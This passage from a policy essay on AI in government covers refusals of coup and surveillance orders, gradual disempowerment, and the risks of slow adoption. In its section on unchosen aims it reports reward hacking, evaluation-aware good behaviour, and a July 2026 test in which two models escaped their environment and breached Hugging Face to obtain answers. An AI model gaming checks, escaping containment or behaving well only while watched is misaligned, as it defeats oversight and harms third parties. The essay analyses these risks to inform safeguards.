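History only partly supports this argument. Officials often go along with unlawful policies, as some did in Robodebt. Soldiers also carry out coups, and the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers mostly try to join the side they expect to win. If so, their refusal is a less reliable safeguard than it seems. An AI system trained to refuse illegal orders might be more dependable than a frightened officer. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, have outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and spread access to the strongest models among several institutions.

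The Pentagon dispute shows how hard it is to decide who should set these refusals. A model that won't carry out mass surveillance limits what a leader can do, but if a company alone chose that limit, the company has a partial veto over an elected government. If the government can remove any limit it dislikes, the limit won't restrain the government. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the appeals ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. It would be better for the legislature to list the orders that every government AI must refuse, whoever supplies it, and for courts to hear disputes about the list. The system could also send a record of each refused order to a parliamentary committee, so that a minister couldn't quietly try again with different wording.

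Power can also shift within a government without a coup. Vaintrob points out that a body that adopts AI faster than others can handle more work and so take on more responsibility. If the executive had thousands of capable agents and the legislature had only a few researchers, the legislature would struggle to check the executive's work. Giving legislators, auditors and courts their own AI tools, from a supplier the executive doesn't choose, would reduce this imbalance.

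### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence even if nobody tries to seize power. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work and the companies that run it paid most of the taxes, governments would have less reason to listen. Each step could look sensible, because an agency that replaced slow staff with a better system would serve people well in the short term. Any agency, company or country that held back would also fall behind its competitors.

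Oil-rich states are the nearest historical comparison, since their governments can raise money without taxing many people. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a long period and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them more authoritarian. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, perhaps because it already had strong institutions. The comparison suggests that citizens' loss of economic leverage can endanger democracy but doesn't always end it. Oil-rich states still need people as soldiers and officials, so the comparison can't show what happens when a government no longer does.

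When the paper appeared, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that this outcome is unlikely if AI systems reliably do what their developers intend without costing much more. People could then use AI advisers to notice that they were losing influence and to defend their interests. He was more worried about a small group using AI to take power. His argument about advisers is strong against the idea that people would gradually lose power without understanding what was happening. It is less convincing if people understand the problem but can't coordinate a response, or if their advisers are much weaker than the government's.

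Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring human influence and strengthening it before it declines. For a single function, a legislature could track how often public objections change a decision and how many people outside the agency still understand the system well enough to challenge it. Authorising the system for only three years would also help, provided the agency keeps enough staff to do the work without it if legislators vote against renewal.

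### Aims that nobody chose

Reinforcement learning can teach a system to pursue the reward instead of the result its developers wanted. An agent in a ministry might then learn to satisfy whatever check officials use, for instance by closing difficult cases to make its average waiting time look shorter.

An AI system with a narrow aim, such as scoring well on a test, can cause serious harm without seeking power if it has enough ability and access. Danielsson describes a July 2026 test of hacking ability in which two OpenAI models, running without some of their usual safeguards, broke out of the test environment and then breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers.

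In Anthropic's case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed as undisputed facts that an LLM's responses can diverge from the goals of the people who trained it and that the risk is greater when it acts with little or no supervision. Danielsson writes that the usual ways of restraining people don't work on an AI system, which has no reason to fear prison or a lost bonus. Neither source measures how often current models pursue the wrong aims.

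A good record in routine work wouldn't prove to a ministry that an AI system can be trusted, because a system that optimizes for good evaluations will usually behave well while it expects someone to check.

Developers can test and retrain an AI system far more thoroughly than any ministry can test its officials. They can give it the same opportunity to misuse its powers thousands of times and change it if it does. Governments should require such tests, run by evaluators the supplier can't overrule, but shouldn't rely on them alone. An agent that allocates antibiotics doesn't need to be able to change its own instructions, delete its logs or approve its own performance report, so separate software should block these actions. Officials also need to be able to switch the agent off without stopping deliveries.

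### The risks of waiting

A government that avoided AI because of these risks would face other dangers. Companies would use AI to find gaps in regulations and write their compliance reports, while officials read those reports one at a time. Danielsson argues that banks' AI systems could satisfy every published rule while the underlying risk grew. In that case, supervisors without comparable tools might see nothing wrong until a crisis began.

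Vaintrob found several signs that the US government was behind on AI in early 2025. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies had relatively few. These figures are old by the standards of AI, and they cover hiring and contracts, not whether agencies did their work worse as a result. Some caution was probably justified, since the models were much weaker then.

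Vaintrob also argues that slow adoption can lead to reckless adoption later. After a disaster or a sudden political demand to modernise, an agency that has avoided AI for years may install a powerful system within weeks. It would have no experienced staff, no test cases and little bargaining power. Gradual adoption gives an agency time to learn from small mistakes, although it can also make officials too comfortable with automation.

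Vaintrob therefore recommends training staff and improving data early, and preparing teams of AI experts who could join an agency in an emergency. Safeguards should be simple enough to keep using in a crisis, because overworked officials will drop burdensome ones first. Adopting AI early doesn't require giving it much authority. A health ministry could use two competing models for advice on ordinary drug shortages, record each model's errors, and agree on contract terms with both suppliers. If a storm then closed the port, the ministry wouldn't have to choose a system in a hurry.
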